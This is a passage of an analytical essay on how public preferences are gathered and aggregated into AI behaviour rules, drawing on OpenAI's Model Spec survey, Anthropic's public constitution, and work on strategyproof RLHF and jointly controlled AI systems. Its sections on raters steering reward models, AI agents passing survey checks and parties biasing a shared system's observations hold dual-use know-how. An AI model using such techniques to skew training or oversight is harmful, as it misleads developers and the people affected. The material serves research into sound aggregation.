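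To compare these rankings with the Spec, the researchers had a reasoning model read the Spec and rank the same answers. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure probably overstates public support for the text. The ranker had already learned from data about human preferences, and OpenAI accepts that this likely affected how the ranker interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training. OpenAI could estimate the size of this effect by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. The average also depends on the prompts, because a survey with more questions about sexual content would probably have found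 less agreement.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But the researcher's method would be hard to use with many more participants.

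The proposals then went through internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not reveal. Summaries of the outcome by the consultancy OwnYourAI and the website LLMBase give three examples:

- Adopted: a clarification about political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the new wording allows content for a broad audience even if it concerns a particular politician or party, as long as it does not manipulate people by exploiting their individual or demographic characteristics.
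- Refused: political content tailored to narrower audiences. Many participants favoured it, but OpenAI cited the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- Deferred: erotica for consenting adults. As LLMBase also reports, participants supported it, but OpenAI wanted more research and product work first.

The refusal shows a limit of the survey. Someone who ranks answers to one request for a persuasive message is not thinking about a campaign that sends a different message to each of ten million voters, so her preference may be sensible for that request but harmful as a general rule. OpenAI's campaigning policy is still consistent with its decision. It prohibits campaigns from creating individualised messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first.

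OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the September 2025 Spec included "several other improvements" based on the exercise, alongside many changes from other sources.

### Deciding and advising

In Anthropic's experiment, once the researchers had fixed the list of statements and the cutoff, an aggregation rule based on consensus scores determined which statements entered the constitution, and no manager could remove one they disliked. But the resulting model was a research model, so the vote did not bind any product.

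OpenAI's exercise changed the rules for products that people use, but no voting rule decided any of the changes. The automated method favoured proposals that raised average agreement, a crude form of aggregation, but it only supplied suggestions to staff. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the same division of authority. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one source of changes, along with internal testing, new policies and new products.

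The latest revision, in October 2026, organises the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and respect for human agency. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document, sets the limits and invites the public to comment. OpenAI's release note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* does not mention a survey.

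Public input has also had an advisory role in Anthropic's products. The model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, reports that Anthropic had added a principle, drawn from its public input work, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Staff chose which principle to add. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that mainly explains the character and values it hopes Claude will have. The announcement credits feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and does not describe a public vote. Earlier public input may have influenced the constitution indirectly, but Anthropic does not present it as the public's work.

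The form of Claude's constitution would also make it harder to vote on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. People can vote separately on 275 short statements, but a long argument about character may stop making sense if voters remove some of its paragraphs.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping the final decision when a survey ignores large-scale risks. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether staff rejected a popular proposal for safety or commercial reasons. A company could limit this problem by announcing beforehand which questions a vote will settle. For instance, it might let the public decide some default behaviours that users can override, while keeping control of the rules against catastrophic harm. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change rules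 higher in the Spec's hierarchy, but it has not made that input binding at any level.

### Are preferences the wrong thing to collect?

A binding vote would not satisfy critics who think preferences are the wrong basis for alignment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference leaves out the values and reasons behind it. For example, two people may both want a chatbot to refuse medical advice, one because she thinks it makes mistakes and the other because he thinks patients should see a doctor. They would vote the same way now but disagree once the chatbot became reliable. Some values may also be impossible to compare on a single scale. And the goal of satisfying preferences does not explain which ones deserve to count, for example whether spiteful ones do.

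Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in it should negotiate and agree on. Similarly, a librarian decides whether to lend a book by following standards such as confidentiality and equal access, not by estimating how much the town would like it to be read. People with very different tastes can accept these standards because each of them benefits from having such a library.

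In *A Matter of Principle?*, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) reach a related view by asking what an AI system owes the people it affects. They see alignment as treating people's claims fairly, according to principles that come from a fair process and can be justified to people with different beliefs. For example, if a user asks a chatbot to write a false accusation against his neighbour, the neighbour's claim not to be defamed still holds even if a thousand readers would enjoy the accusation.

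Voting on principles answers part of this objection. Participants in Anthropic's experiment voted on how an AI system should behave, which is closer to choosing norms for a role than picking the nicer of two answers. Group-aware consensus is also a way to find principles that people with different views accept. Huang and colleagues cite Gabriel's earlier argument that the aim should be principles "widely held to be fair", and present their method as one step towards a fair process because everyone has an equal vote.

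But agreeing with a statement only expresses a preference about a principle. Polis did not require participants to give reasons or respond to objections, and people could agree that a chatbot should be "fair and impartial" while meaning different things by it. OpenAI's survey did better in this respect because participants had to explain their rankings of specific answers, although they never had to persuade one another.

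Wide support also does not guarantee that a principle treats everyone's claims fairly. One of the opening statements in the Anthropic experiment was "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives". Anthropic's own constitution has four principles on this subject, but the public one has none. All the voters lived in the United States, so most people with the strongest claim to such a principle had no say. A different sample of voters might have kept it, but a principle that matters greatly to 5 per cent of people and hardly at all to the rest could fail in any sample.

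The view based on norms faces the difficulty that people also disagree about norms. The hundred people in the earlier example were divided between political neutrality and frankness, which are both respectable standards for an assistant. If negotiation fails, someone has to choose between them, and a company that simply announces what everyone could reasonably accept has made the choice itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give good reasons to improve what people vote on and to have them discuss it first, but the discussion may still end in a vote.

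Such a vote would be more informative if it covered cases where principles conflict. Participants could consider whether a chatbot should tell a frightening story to an adult who asks for one, hear the reasons on each side, and then vote on a rule. Huang and colleagues recommend both deliberation and specific cases. OpenAI says the only way to confirm a proposed rule is to ask people directly about the rule and its effects on the model's behaviour.

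## Manipulation by participants

The people who ranked answers for OpenAI had little reason to misstate their views because staff would make the final decision, but a binding vote would give them a reason to do so. Suppose five people rate from 0 to 10 how permissive a model should be, and the developer adopts the average. Their honest ratings are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, which average 4.6. The person whose honest rating is 7 finds that too strict, so she reports 10 instead and raises the average to 5.2. If the developer had used the median (the middle rating), the result would have been 5 whichever number she reported.

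The person at 7 could move the median only by reporting a number below 5, which would take it further from 7. The person at 6 is in the same position, the people at 2 and 3 could only push the median up, and the person at 5 already has what she wants. So nobody gains by lying if each person wants the result as close as possible to her own rating.

Averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate. These five people will stop changing their ratings once they report 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, because none of them can then bring the average closer to her own view. The average is then 5, which is a reasonable decision, but the ratings are useless for any other purpose, because a developer who reused them would wrongly conclude that four of the five people hold extreme views.

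### Several qualities at once

Medians lose this protection when people judge more than one quality. Suppose three raters each give weights to detail and caution. The developer takes the median weight for each quality and picks the answer with the highest weighted sum. Answer A has 2 units of detail and 2 of caution, while answer B has 3 of detail and none of caution.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on caution | Value of A | Value of B |
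|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Omar | 10 | 6 | 32 | 30 |
| Pia | 2 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Median weights | 5 | 4 | 18 | 15 |

If everyone is honest, A wins, and Omar and Pia both prefer it. But if Nina claims a weight of 10 on detail, the median for detail rises to 10, and B wins by 30 to 28. Moving that median away from her true weight would not help her if detail were the only issue, but here it offsets the median weight on caution, which she cannot lower.

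The trick works because the developer has to trade detail against caution. If there were also an answer with 3 units of detail and 2 of caution, it would win whatever Nina claimed.

### What one rater can do to a reward model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who choose their feedback to steer the trained model. It starts with an existing method that learns separate weights for each rater and then maximises average welfare.

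In their example, one rater values only the first of two features and the other values only the second. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. A is better overall, with a total value of 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, her false dislike cancels the other rater's real preference and B wins. Her value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

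MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help whoever is worst off, is vulnerable to the same lie. If a rater claims to dislike the second feature, A appears to leave her with nothing, so the method switches to B.

A single rater can do far more damage by exploiting a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten raters each put a weight of 1 on accuracy, and the method accepts weights up to 10. Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy. Answer B scores 0 on accuracy and 1 on length, and its slight humour is worth 0.01 to an eleventh rater. If she claims a weight of 10 on length, B beats A by 10 to 9.9. She gains 0.01, while the others lose a total of 9.9. The lie works because the others honestly report mild preferences, so capping weights closer to what people typically report would make it harder.

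### The price of honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can remove raters' incentive to lie without sacrificing welfare. With *k* raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable welfare, however much data the developer collects.

The proof turns a training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and Gibbard's extension of it to rules that use chance. A strategyproof method must then follow one rater, choose between two fixed answers, or pick at random among procedures of these kinds. Suppose each of a hundred raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. The second choice has a total value of 99, but a method that follows one rater selects her favourite, which has a total value of 1.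 Choosing between two fixed answers doesn't help either, because the shared second choice could be any of a great many answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method under which lying gains a rater very little. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Find the range of weights that would plausibly explain those comparisons.
3. Work out which medians, feature by feature, are possible within everyone's ranges.
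4. Score each way the model could behave by the least favourable of these medians, and train the model to behave in the way with the highest score.

The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons she makes, so quadrupling her comparisons roughly halves the possible gain. The bound also requires her comparisons to be informative about everything the model might learn to do, because a lie could lead it to any of those behaviours. Ordinary guarantees need good data only on the best behaviour.

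If raters are honest, the loss of average welfare is at most of order √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*). Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. To double the number of raters without enlarging the second term, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

These guarantees depend on the strong assumption that the developer can adjust every feature independently. Nina's example violates it, and so would most real chatbots, since an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. The proof of the welfare guarantee also assumes that the median of the raters' weights approaches their average as more raters join, which doesn't happen when opinions are lopsided. If 60 per cent of people give caution a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it −3, the median is 1 and the average is −0.6, however many people the developer asks. The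 method would then make the model more cautious, even though the negative average means it should be less cautious.

### Menus set by everyone else

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask which rules are strategyproof once people have reported their weights, leaving aside how to estimate those weights. They treat a model's work as a series of queries, each a choice between two answers. For each query, they multiply the difference between the two answers' features by the amount by which the model's chance of choosing the first answer exceeds one half. The average over all queries is the model's impact, a vector with one number per feature.

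A person's welfare is the sum of the model's impact on each feature multiplied by her weight on that feature. A welfare of zero means she does as well as she would if the model chose at random. For example, if a model's impact is 0.4 on detail and −0.1 on caution, someone who gives both a weight of 1 gains 0.3, while someone who gives detail 1 and caution 5 loses 0.1. Because welfare is linear in the impact, a lottery over several models gives each person the same welfare as the average of the models' impacts would.

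Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a result from 1990 to show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it amounts to always giving each person the item she likes best from a menu of possible impacts that depends only on what everyone else reports.

The five ratings illustrate the same principle. With the others at 2, 3, 5 and 6, the fifth person can bring about any median from 3 to 5. The closest to her ideal of 7 is 5, which she gets by reporting honestly. Under averaging, she can bring about any result from 3.2 to 5.2, but an honest report gets her only 4.6.

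One way to construct such menus is to hold a separate vote between two answers to every query. The developer works out from each person's weights which answer she prefers, and counts only that. Exaggerating the strength of her preference then changes nothing, and backing the other answer can only hurt her. This holds for any voting rule under which extra support never counts against an answer. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because each vote has only two options. But a chatbot can usually write far more than two answers, so someone still has to choose which pair to put to a vote.

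Random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and follows it, is a special case, with a new draw for every query. A developer does not need a separate model for every participant, because a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare, or as close to it as the developer likes.

Ordinary RLHF closely resembles this rule. If the training queries match those in use, and each rater labels the same share of every query, RLHF affects people as if the system drew a rater at random and copied her choice, which may vary from one occasion to the next. If a rater would honestly pick an answer 73 per cent of the time, she can more than double her influence by always picking it, because her lead over an even split rises from 23 points to 50. If every rater did this, RLHF would become random dictatorship, and nobody could gain by exaggerating further. But the developer could no longer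 use variation in raters' choices to learn how much they care, and the welfare guarantees of Gölz and colleagues depend on that information.

### What random dictatorship costs, and who pays

In the worst case, random dictatorship loses almost all the achievable welfare, because it ignores how much people care. Suppose an answer benefits 99 people by 1 unit each and harms the one remaining person by 200. That answer lowers total welfare by 101 units, but random dictatorship selects it 99 per cent of the time.

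Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss on four sets of real choices. The food data come from Lee and colleagues' project in Pittsburgh, the trolley data from the Moral Machine, and the chatbot data from 2,387 people who compared answers. The table shows how much welfare random dictatorship loses compared with the model that is best on average. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a query, so a margin of 66 points means an average split of 83 to 17.

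| Decision | Welfare lost | Majority margin | New choices that the fitted weights predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The rule loses more welfare when people are more evenly split. The kidney and food participants mostly agreed on which features were good but differed on how much those features mattered, while participants in the other two groups often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad.

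The trolley figure is the least reliable, because the fitted weights predicted only 60 per cent of new choices, when guessing would get 50 per cent. Some of the apparent disagreement may be error in the weights, which would make the loss look larger than it is. The food figure comes from just 19 people. All four figures measure only the welfare lost by protecting against manipulation. The experiments did not simulate lying, so they do not show how much welfare a manipulable rule would lose once people exploited it.

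On the chatbot data, random dictatorship, RLHF and the model with the highest average welfare all left some people worse off than random choice would have. When people's choices were consistent, however, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than the other two methods. It gives people with unusual views their way on some queries, which a model that maximises average welfare may never do.

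Wojtowicz and colleagues can also guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. On the chatbot data this removed the worst outcomes, but protecting a few people with unusual preferences reduced everyone else's welfare. The guarantee could also bring back the incentive to lie. If people get extra weight by appearing badly off, some will overstate how much an answer would hurt them, as the rater did under MaxMin-RLHF.

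### Is manipulation too hard to work out?

An organiser who finds random dictatorship unacceptable might hope that opportunities to manipulate exist but are too hard to find. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) traces this idea to a 1989 paper by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick. Researchers have since proved that, under many voting rules, it is NP-hard for a group of manipulators to work out which ballots would make their favourite win. Roughly speaking, no known method can solve every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (2014) explains that these proofs hold even when the manipulators know the rule and all the honest votes. Under the single transferable vote (instant runoff when there is one winner), the problem is NP-hard even for a lone manipulator.

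But NP-hardness means only that some elections are difficult to manipulate. The computer scientist Toby Walsh tested the single transferable vote and found it easy to manipulate in practice. After reviewing this and similar work, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) concluded that computational hardness is not an effective barrier to manipulation in many settings.

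Elections with few options offer no protection against manipulation, because a voter who knows the other ballots can try every possible ranking. Three options allow only six rankings, and a computer can quickly check even the 3.6 million or so that ten options allow. The 2011 paper proves that with three options, under any reasonable rule, a randomly chosen voter who submits a random false ranking has a non-negligible chance of gaining.

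In defense of the hardness results, *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) argued that worst-case hardness is a natural first step, since a problem that is always easy offers no protection, and that the average-case models of the time proved less than some people thought. It also justified the approach by describing manipulators as software agents with limited computing power and no human intuition. This justification is much less reassuring now that people can get help from capable AI systems.

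In practice, not knowing how others will vote has probably protected elections better than computational hardness has. AI can weaken this protection too. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) trained neural networks to manipulate elections without full knowledge of the other ballots, and noted that people could use such a network themselves. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) summarises earlier work in which large enough networks learned to benefit from manipulation under every rule tested, given only the winner of each head-to-head contest. A participant could also ask a chatbot to explain the rule and suggest a ballot. A language model that predicts people's votes for a developer can do the same for a manipulator.

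Stronger manipulators can also defeat rules that designers have tested only against weak ones. An and Du describe auction mechanisms that researchers train as neural networks. During training, an algorithm searches for lies that would profit a bidder, and the network learns to make them unprofitable. If the search misses the best lies, the mechanism appears to resist manipulation until someone finds them. A voting rule trained this way would have the same problem.

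### Fake participants

Strategyproofness depends on each person having only one ballot. Suppose the person who rated permissiveness at 7 creates four fake accounts that all report 10. The ratings are now 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 10, 10 and 10, and the median is 7, her preferred rating. Under random dictatorship, if the fake accounts copied her preferences, she would decide five queries in nine.

Rules that protect minorities can be especially vulnerable to manipulation. In Anthropic's public constitution experiment, each statement received about 50 votes from the smaller opinion group. If 40 of those 50 people and 95 per cent of the larger group support a statement, its score is 0.76, above the cutoff of 0.723. Three fake accounts that join the smaller group and vote against it would lower the score to 0.717 and exclude the statement.

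Fake accounts are also becoming harder to detect. Online surveys often include attention checks, simple questions that catch bots and careless respondents. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard checks, remembered its earlier answers, and matched its writing to the person's level of education. Westwood also showed that someone could instruct it to shift the result of a poll. His experiment did not measure how many survey respondents are already fake.

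People manipulated public consultations before language models existed. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the US communications regulator about net neutrality in 2017 were fake. Repeated wording is one clue to such campaigns, but a language model can remove it by writing every comment differently.

Real people also submit text that AI has written. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that about a third of participants on an online research platform had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Using a model to put one's own view into words is not cheating, and the help may matter most to people who find writing difficult. But they also found that AI-written answers were more alike than human ones. Methods that build slates or group statements from what people write could therefore count similarity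 that comes from a chatbot as public agreement.

Organisers can stop one person from voting many times by requiring proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. The issuer has to recognise anyone who applies twice, usually from an identity document or a body scan. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting such data.

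Cryptography can reduce the loss of privacy. In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which let someone prove to a website that she is a real person without revealing who she is. Websites could not link her accounts, so the organizers of a consultation would not learn her name and the credential's issuer would not learn her opinions. The issuer would still need to tell people apart, and people who lack documents or are unwilling to have their bodies scanned could be excluded. A credential also would not show who had written an answer, because its owner could sell it or let an AI agent use it.

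An organiser can avoid some of these problems by inviting a random sample instead of opening the process to everyone. A citizens' assembly that sends its invitations by post and meets in person is hard to fill with fake members, though volunteers may still lie about themselves to improve their chances in the lottery. An online survey of a thousand people is much cheaper, but its organiser has to trust the recruitment company that the respondents are real.

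## One system controlled by several parties

Fake accounts matter less when the participants are two governments or a few companies that already know one another. Such parties might share one powerful AI system to avoid a race that would leave each less time to make its own system safe. They would have to agree beforehand on how the system should weigh their interests. The obvious method, adding up their utilities with fixed weights, can fail if they also disagree about facts.

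### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities. The economist John Harsanyi considered lotteries, which are choices whose outcomes have known probabilities. His theorem has three conditions:

- Each party's preferences follow the axioms of expected utility theory. Every outcome then has a number, its utility, and the party prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility.
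- The group's preferences follow the same axioms.
- If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. The weights can all be positive if the group must also prefer any lottery that some party prefers and no party opposes, as in the version in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem*.

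Suppose project X is worth 10 to one country and 0 to another, project Y is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second, and project Z is worth 5 to each. Both countries are indifferent between Z and a coin toss between X and Y, so the group must be too. The group's utility for Z is therefore halfway between its utilities for X and Y, as it would be in a weighted sum. Anyone who wants the group to favour Z because it is more equal has to reject one of the conditions.

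Harsanyi's theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility result because it uses choices between lotteries, which show how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another, as rankings do not. The theorem doesn't set the weights, so the parties would have to bargain over them. It still holds approximately when the group departs slightly from unanimity. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if a group violates the unanimity conditions by no more than some margin, its utility stays within half that margin of a weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

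### Parties that predict different things

Harsanyi's lotteries have probabilities that everyone accepts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) examines what happens when each party has its own probabilities. It came three years before Critch's essay on preparing social choice methods early.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 27 (90 per cent of 30), so both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

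A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. It splits the cake if each person's weight is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise favours the same person whatever the colour. Even if the weights make two options tie, one person can expect at most 20. If Alice and Bob could each get 22 by buying separate robots, they would refuse to share any robot with fixed weights, but both would accept the bet.

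Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state the general result. A policy specifies what the system will do after every possible series of observations. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, where each party judges by its own beliefs. As the parties can also randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

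w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some initial weights w₁ and w₂. Here E₁[U₁] is the utility that party 1 expects, given its own beliefs. That expectation is an average over everything the system might observe, in which each possibility counts in proportion to the probability party 1 gave it. Once the system has observed *o*, it should therefore maximise

w₁P₁(*o*)E₁[U₁ | *o*] + w₂P₂(*o*)E₂[U₂ | *o*],

where P₁(*o*) is the probability that party 1 gave in advance to those observations, given the system's actions. Each party's weight is thus multiplied by how well it predicted what the system saw. If the parties share the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights never changes, which is Harsanyi's case. The result also holds for more than two parties.

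Suppose two companies start with equal weights of 0.5. Company A gives an event a probability of 0.9 and company B gives it 0.3. If the event happens, multiplying each company's weight by its probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which become 0.75 and 0.25 when rescaled to add up to 1.

| What the system observes | Weight of company A | Weight of company B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The event happens | 0.75 | 0.25 |
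| The event does not happen | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Company A expects its weight to average about 0.69 after the observation (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125), and company B expects the same for its own weight (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875). Both can accept the arrangement beforehand because each expects to gain influence, although their weights will still add up to 1. If three such events happened in a row, company A's weight would rise to 0.96.

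A party that forecasts well therefore gains more control over the system's goals, even though its own goals are no better than before. Critch admits this is a little counterintuitive, but any other arrangement leaves out a bet that both parties would have liked to make.

A party may refuse to sign an agreement even if the policy it sets is Pareto-optimal. Critch points out that a policy that serves party 1 and ignores party 2 is Pareto-optimal. The parties still have to find initial weights that give each of them more than it could get without an agreement.

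Parties' weights can also change over time if some value future results less than others do. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, but one values next year's results at 90 per cent of this year's and the other at 50 per cent. The plan that maximises their weighted sum today gives them weights of 0.64 and 0.36 next year. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) addresses this problem and, as its title indicates, holds that combining such objectives consistently requires rewards that depend on the past as well as the present.

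### Negotiable reinforcement learning

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, turned the theorem into an algorithm. They imagine that a hidden coin toss decides which of two parties is right about both how the world works and which goals to pursue. The coin's probabilities are the parties' initial weights. If a system updates its beliefs about the coin in the ordinary way and maximises expected utility, it shifts the weights exactly as the theorem requires. Designers can therefore use existing planning methods for a single decision-maker.

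They tested it on a simulated frozen lake, a small grid on which the system moves one square at a time. Party 1 wanted the system to reach one goal and believed that every move would succeed. Party 2 wanted it to reach another goal and believed that it would slip to a neighbouring square on a fifth of its moves.

In a world without slipping, the system first headed for party 2's goal, then turned towards party 1's after eight successful moves. If the weights had started equal, those moves would have shifted them to about 0.86 for party 1 and 0.14 for party 2. In a world with slipping, the first move slipped. Party 1 had said slipping was impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the system went to party 2's goal.

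Party 1's mistake was to give slips a probability of zero. After one slip, its weight fell to zero, and no later success could raise it. If it had given slips a probability of just 1 per cent, one slip would have reduced its weight from 0.5 to about 0.05, and it could have recovered some influence later. A government that joined such an agreement would need to be very careful about what it declared impossible.

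Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party would expect at each step, using 100 simulated runs based on that party's own beliefs. Party 2's expectations stayed high until the system turned away from its goal, then fell sharply, while Party 1's fell sharply at the first slip. They ran the simulations because a losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating.

### Keeping the loser in the agreement

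If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, although an even split would have given him 20. If he can still switch off the robot, he has a reason to do so. Critch and Russell note that their approach can lead to successful agreements only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave for later work the case where the parties keep some control over the system.

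One solution is to make sure that neither party can withdraw alone, but it would be hard to get two rival states to accept this. Another is to limit the loser's losses. Suppose Bob could leave after seeing a red cake and get something worth 10. The robot could toss a coin between giving Alice the whole cake and splitting it evenly, which is worth 25 on average to Alice and 10 to Bob. If it reverses their roles when the cake is green, each of them expects 23.5 in advance. That is less than 27 but better than an even split, and the loser has nothing to gain by leaving before the toss.

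The parties would also need to trust the system's observations. Once a party's influence depends on the accuracy of its predictions, it gains by feeding the system evidence that fits them. An agreement between states would therefore have to protect the sensors and data as carefully as the weights.

### Should anyone respect such a bet?

Some economists doubt that unanimous support for a bet is a good reason to make it. Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity" because people's different beliefs and goals happen to cancel out, according to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022). *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel that both men want to fight because each expects to win. The paper would require a group to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the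 relevant probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of theirs.

With equal weights on both, a robot that followed this rule would assign red and green equal probability and split the cake, giving the two people a total of 40. Under the bet they receive a total of 30 whatever the colour, so they cannot both receive the 27 that each expects.

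*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that does not require people to agree. An exchange passes if everyone involved would still want it under some single set of beliefs. The cake bet fails because Alice would want it only if the chance of red were above two thirds, and Bob only if it were below one third.

This objection is strong if someone is designing the system to benefit both parties, but weaker if the parties would otherwise build rival systems, because people who can each get 22 elsewhere have no reason to accept an even split worth 20. Governments, however, would be betting their citizens' welfare on a forecast that citizens on the losing side may never have shared.

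Agreement about probabilities can mislead as well. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses "complementary ignorance", where people agree only because each lacks what the others know. Suppose two states have each inspected a different half of a system and found no fault, and each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a fault in the other half. Both oppose switching the system on, though together they know it has no fault. Critch assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree, and he lists the exchange of private information as an unsolved problem. A party might, for example, give up some weight in return for what another has learned.

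Finding out what the parties believe is also difficult. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper by Desai and colleagues, one reviewer doubted that parties could or would state their beliefs precisely enough, and thought people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal but unfair one. Another objected that the method was planning, not learning, because it takes the parties' models of the world as given. Economists have since studied groups whose individual members cannot settle on one probability. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a principle under which, if one party puts a risk at 10 to 20 per cent and another at 40 to 60, the group's range must lie between 10 and 60.

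The cake example shows that a party can gain by misreporting its beliefs, although the second reviewer also thought that parties would have no reason to cheat, since accurate predictions increase a party's influence. Suppose Alice pretends to think that both colours are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight still rises to 0.83, and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to 0.36, so the robot splits the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. Alice now expects 29 instead of 27, while Bob, by his own beliefs, expects 18 instead of 27.

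### Learning goals from people who may mislead

Parties can also misstate their goals. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI system that acts for several people and has to infer what they want from what they do. In the one-person version, called an assistance game, the person wants the system to understand her correctly, but when there are several people, each may gain if the system overestimates how much she cares. If they care only about what the system does later, the impossibility result that limits strategyproof training also applies.

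A common way for a system to learn from demonstrations is to find the goals that would make its behavior match the average of what people did. Suppose one person drives at 30 km/h to show a delivery robot how fast to go, and a second person wants it to go at 50. If the second person drives at 70, the average is 50, and she gets the speed she wants. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a computer can work out the best misleading demonstration efficiently even in more complicated settings. In a grid experiment in an earlier version of the paper (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), honesty was best for a person whose goals overlapped with the other's, but a misleading route was better when their goals conflicted.

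Their solution relies on real demonstrations having consequences. The woman who drives at 70 has to put up with the speed herself. A vote between three options illustrates the effect. Suppose a voter values them at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two voters have split between her second and third choices. An honest vote creates a three-way tie, broken at random, which is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice instead, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she misreports.

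Now suppose she votes by carrying out an option herself and receives its value as she does so. Voting honestly is worth 0.83 in total (0.5 + 0.33) and misreporting is worth 0.8, so she votes honestly. With three voters and three options, this change gives someone a reason to misreport for only one ninth of the possible preferences, down from one third.

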